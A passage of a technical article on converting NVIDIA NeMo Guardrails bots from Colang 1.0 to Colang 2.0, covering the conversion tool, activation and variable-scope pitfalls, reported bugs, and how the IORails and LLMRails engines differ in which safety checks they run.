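    or user said "Good morning"

flow bot express greeting $name
  bot say "Hello, {$name}!"

flow greeting
  user expressed greeting
  $name = await GetUserNameAction()
  bot express greeting $name

flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate greeting
```

NVIDIA's convention is to use the past tense to name flows for what the user does and the imperative to name flows for what the bot should do. Action names use camel case and end in `Action`. The name now reaches the reply as a parameter because `bot express greeting` cannot access variables that belong to `greeting`.

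The developer must also set `colang_version: "2.x"` in `config.yml`. LLMRails, the library's full-featured engine, uses this setting to choose the runtime, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*.

### What the converter does

The converter goes through a folder and rewrites every file ending in `.co`. Under the rules in NVIDIA's *Migrating from Colang 1 to Colang 2*, the greeting script should come out roughly like this:

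```
flow user express greeting
  user said "Hi"
    or user said "Good morning"

@active
flow express_greeting
  user express greeting
  global $name
  $name = await GetUserNameAction
  bot express greeting

flow bot express greeting
  bot say "Hello, $name!"
```

By default, the tool also adds a `main` flow. The `@active` line marks a flow that needs activation. The original flow had no name, so the tool makes one from the user intent. The tool doesn't change `express` to `expressed`, which is harmless, but a developer who later renames the flow also has to change every statement that calls it.

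The last line needs fixing by hand. Colang 2.0 requires `{$name}` inside text, and none of the conversion rules NVIDIA lists adds the braces, so the bot would presumably greet everyone as "$name". The tool adds `global` to global variables, but NVIDIA doesn't specify where, so the developer should check that the keyword appears in both the flow that sets the name and the flow that reads it.

These gaps are understandable because the tool uses regular expressions to find and replace text. NVIDIA warns that it can change text that merely looks like code. For example, one rule replaces `stop` with `abort`, so it's worth checking whether the tool has changed "stop" in comments and bot messages. The tool also can't convert flow names that contain `-`, `+`, "and" or "or".

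If the tool can't read or write a file, it logs the error and moves on, which can leave a folder with both old and new syntax. It keeps the original files under new names, but NVIDIA still recommends version control so that developers can compare the original and converted files. The `--validate` option, which is off by default, runs the output through the Colang parser. This can only find invalid syntax, not changes in behaviour, and NVIDIA tells developers to review every conversion by hand. When it introduced the tool in version 0.10.0, NVIDIA said only that it handles "a significant part of the conversion".

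The converter writes any rails in `config.yml` to a new Colang file, `_rails.co`. It doesn't change Python files, so the developer should check that the runtime still finds each custom function under its new action name.

Developers who adopted the alpha version of Colang 2.0 can also use the converter, with `--from-version '2.0-alpha'`. NVIDIA renamed many standard flows in the beta. For example, `catch undefined flows` became `notification of undefined flow start`. Alpha bots kept their own copies of the core library in files with names starting with `ccl_`, and NVIDIA tells developers to remove these files and import the new standard library. A few flows, including `track user presence state`, have no replacement, so developers who need them must copy them into their own scripts.

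### Defaults that change behaviour

In Colang 1.0, all flows were active from the start. A Colang 2.0 script has to activate them and also has to enable the language model. The table shows how the Colang 2.0 rules apply to the handwritten greeting with different contents in `main`. The script does not contain the phrase "Hey, morning!"

| What `main` activates | Reply to "Hi" | Reply to "Hey, morning!" |
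|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| `greeting` | Scripted greeting | None |
| `llm continuation` | Whatever the model generates | Whatever the model generates |
| Both | Scripted greeting | Scripted greeting, if the model recognises the intent |

A missing flow is harder to notice when a bot activates only `llm continuation` than when it stays silent, because the bot still answers a greeting politely even though the scripted flow never runs. If the inactive flow were a refusal, the model could answer a question the developer meant to block. A good test therefore checks for the exact scripted wording, not just a sensible reply.

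The converter's `@active` lines should handle activation if the tool marks the right flows. NVIDIA doesn't document whether the `main` flow that the converter adds also activates `llm continuation`. If a converted bot responds to "Hi" but ignores "Hey, morning!", the first thing to check is whether `llm continuation` is active.

Variable scope is the other common problem. In Colang 1.0 variables were global by default, so one flow could set `$verified` after an identity check and a refund flow could read it. In Colang 2.0 each flow has its own `$verified` unless the flows declare it `global`. If the developer forgets the declaration, the refund flow doesn't get the result of the identity check, and it may block valid refunds or allow invalid ones, depending on how the script treats a missing value.

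Colang 2.0 also has no default global variables, so a script that relied on one must get the value another way. For example, an input rail can receive the user's message as a parameter.

The conversion tool replaces `execute` with `await`, so converting a bot doesn't make its actions run in parallel. A developer who wants two actions to overlap has to rewrite those lines with `start`.

### Reported problems and NVIDIA's fixes

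Early users of the Colang 2.0 beta could not use NVIDIA's ready-made rails. In 2024, PeerBoerner1 asked how to call rails such as `self check input` in GitHub discussion 602, *Calling provided guardrails with colang v2*. The user had defined the rails in the configuration file and tried them with and without a flow, but kept getting an error that the rail "does not exist". Someone familiar with NVIDIA's plans replied that Colang 2.0 couldn't use these rails yet, and that version 0.10 of NeMo Guardrails would add support in about three weeks. NVIDIA added it in version 0.10.0.

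NVIDIA's Colang guide still calls that support incomplete. But NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, which lists individual checks, shows every built-in input, output and retrieval check as working in both versions of the language. The list is probably more reliable, because NVIDIA derives it from the manifests, the files that declare what each rail needs and does. Since the two sources disagree, it still makes sense to test each rail after converting a bot.

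A later fault affected the command-line chat, which developers use to try out their scripts. Colang 2.x chats raised a `TypeError`, Python's error for a value of the wrong type, because the library incorrectly converted between a Python dictionary and the runtime's state object. NVIDIA fixed this in version 0.19.0, released on 3 December 2025. A month earlier, in version 0.18.0, it had restored a test that its developers had skipped because of a problem with serialization (turning an object in memory into data that a program can store or send) in Colang 2.0.

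A breaking change in version 0.22.0, released on 22 May 2026, also affected the state object. NVIDIA's GitHub release notes list it as "Reject Colang 2.0 public runtime state". An earlier version of NVIDIA's server reference described a state object that the server, which lets applications use the library over HTTP, returned for use in later requests. According to the current *NeMo Guardrails Library API Server Endpoints Reference*, the server does not return Colang 2.0 state and responds with an error to any request that contains it. The server also rejects Colang 2.0 requests that include a `thread_id`, which Colang 1.0 applications can use to continue a stored conversation.

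This is a serious restriction for a bot with multi-step flows. Suppose that in a refund flow, the bot asks "Shall I refund this order?" and waits for a yes. If the yes arrives in a new HTTP request, the server can't restore the waiting flow, so the refund never happens. To continue the flow, the developer has to run the library inside a Python application and pass the state object between turns.

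NVIDIA gives no reason for the change in its release notes and leaves it out of the list of breaking changes in its documentation. Security is one possible reason, since the server reference directs developers to the "trusted in-process Python API". A Colang 2.0 state object records which flows are running and what they are waiting for, so a client who could edit it might be able to skip a safety check. The server still accepts state for Colang 1.0, but that state is a list of past events. Reliability may also be a reason, since there were earlier problems converting and serializing the Colang 2.0 object.

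One user's question and a few changelog entries can't show how often developers run into problems with Colang 2.0. Features for Colang 1.0 have had faults too. In version 0.18.0, NVIDIA fixed two cases in which parallel rails failed to set the flag that stops processing after a violation.

Upgrading the library can cause problems unrelated to the language. In version 0.24.0, for example, NVIDIA removed `output_mapping`, a parameter for interpreting the results of custom Python checks, and code that still passes it raises an error. A developer with an old installation can distinguish these problems from conversion problems by upgrading the library and testing the Colang 1.0 scripts before converting them.

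### How IORails affects the choice

LLMRails runs each built-in check as a Colang flow, while IORails reads the check's manifest and calls its Python action directly. NVIDIA optimised IORails for low latency, but gives no timings in its comparison of the two engines.

When NVIDIA introduced IORails in version 0.21.0, developers had to switch it on, and it ran only NVIDIA's own checks for content safety, topics and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions). IORails now runs most of the checks in the catalogue. NVIDIA recommends that Python developers create a `Guardrails` object, which chooses the engine automatically. It chooses IORails if the configuration uses Colang 1.0, contains only checks that IORails can run, and doesn't supply its own model object. Otherwise it normally falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason. A Colang 2.0 configuration therefore never runs on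 IORails.

These are the numbers of built-in checks that each engine could run in late November 2026:

| Where the check applies | Built-in checks | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Input | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Output | 36 | 36 | 29 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Individual tool calls | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Individual tool results | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 81 | 68 |

NVIDIA's introduction to the list gives totals of 86, 80 and 67, but the entries add up to 87, 81 and 68. An earlier version listed IORails as running 31 of 32 input checks and 28 of 35 output checks, so its coverage has kept pace as the list has grown.

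The only input check that IORails can't run is a heuristic test for jailbreaks. NVIDIA treats this as temporary, because the test shares a manifest with another check and IORails can't determine which software packages the test needs. Six of the seven missing output checks are harder to add, because they need the passages that the application retrieved and IORails has no retrieval pipeline. The seventh, a hallucination check, needs the prompt that produced the bot's last reply.

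A bot that only checks inputs and outputs usually moves from the IORails engine to LLMRails when it is converted to Colang 2.0. The checks should give the same results, because both engines call the same Python actions. But the bot loses some features, including limits on simultaneous requests and standardised metrics for tokens and response times. Its refusals may also change, because IORails returns a fixed message, while in LLMRails the Colang flow determines the message.

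Developers who set `require_iorails=True` get an error instead of a fallback. The setting also reveals a missing software package when the application starts. With LLMRails, the problem appears only when a request first triggers the affected check, so after a conversion the developer should send at least one test message through every rail.

Per-tool checks are the only case with no automatic fallback. They let a developer attach a rule to a particular tool, such as one that rejects certain arguments in a payment call. The six built-in checks use regular expressions, a small expression language or a language model, and they run only on IORails. If a Colang 2.0 configuration contains any of them, `Guardrails(config)` raises a `ValueError`. A developer can force LLMRails with `use_iorails=False`, but that engine doesn't run per-tool checks, so this is no substitute for removing or replacing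 them.

A Colang 2.0 developer can still protect tools in other ways, such as writing a flow that awaits a custom Python check and calls the tool only if the check passes. It is less clear whether LLMRails has the library's general validation of tool calls and results, because NVIDIA lists it for both engines in its feature comparison but only for IORails in the newer list of checks.

Many bots need LLMRails, which runs both versions of Colang, because it is the only engine with dialog flows, custom Python actions, retrieval checks and safety checks on images. The greeting bot has a dialog flow and a custom action, so it would run on LLMRails before and after conversion, and IORails is no reason for such a bot to avoid Colang 2.0.

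There is little reason to convert a bot that only needs faster checks, since Colang 1.0 now has parallel rails too. Both engines support the setting for input checks, `rails.input.parallel`, and a message is rejected as soon as one check blocks it. But if a configuration contains a rail that rewrites text, such as one that masks names, IORails runs all the checks in sequence so that later ones receive the rewritten text.

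IORails can also run input checks while the main model is writing its answer, and discard the answer if a check blocks the message. This hides some or all of the delay from the checks, but it doesn't work for streamed replies or with input rails that rewrite the message. LLMRails doesn't offer this option, so a developer who converts to Colang 2.0 to speed up input checks would lose it.
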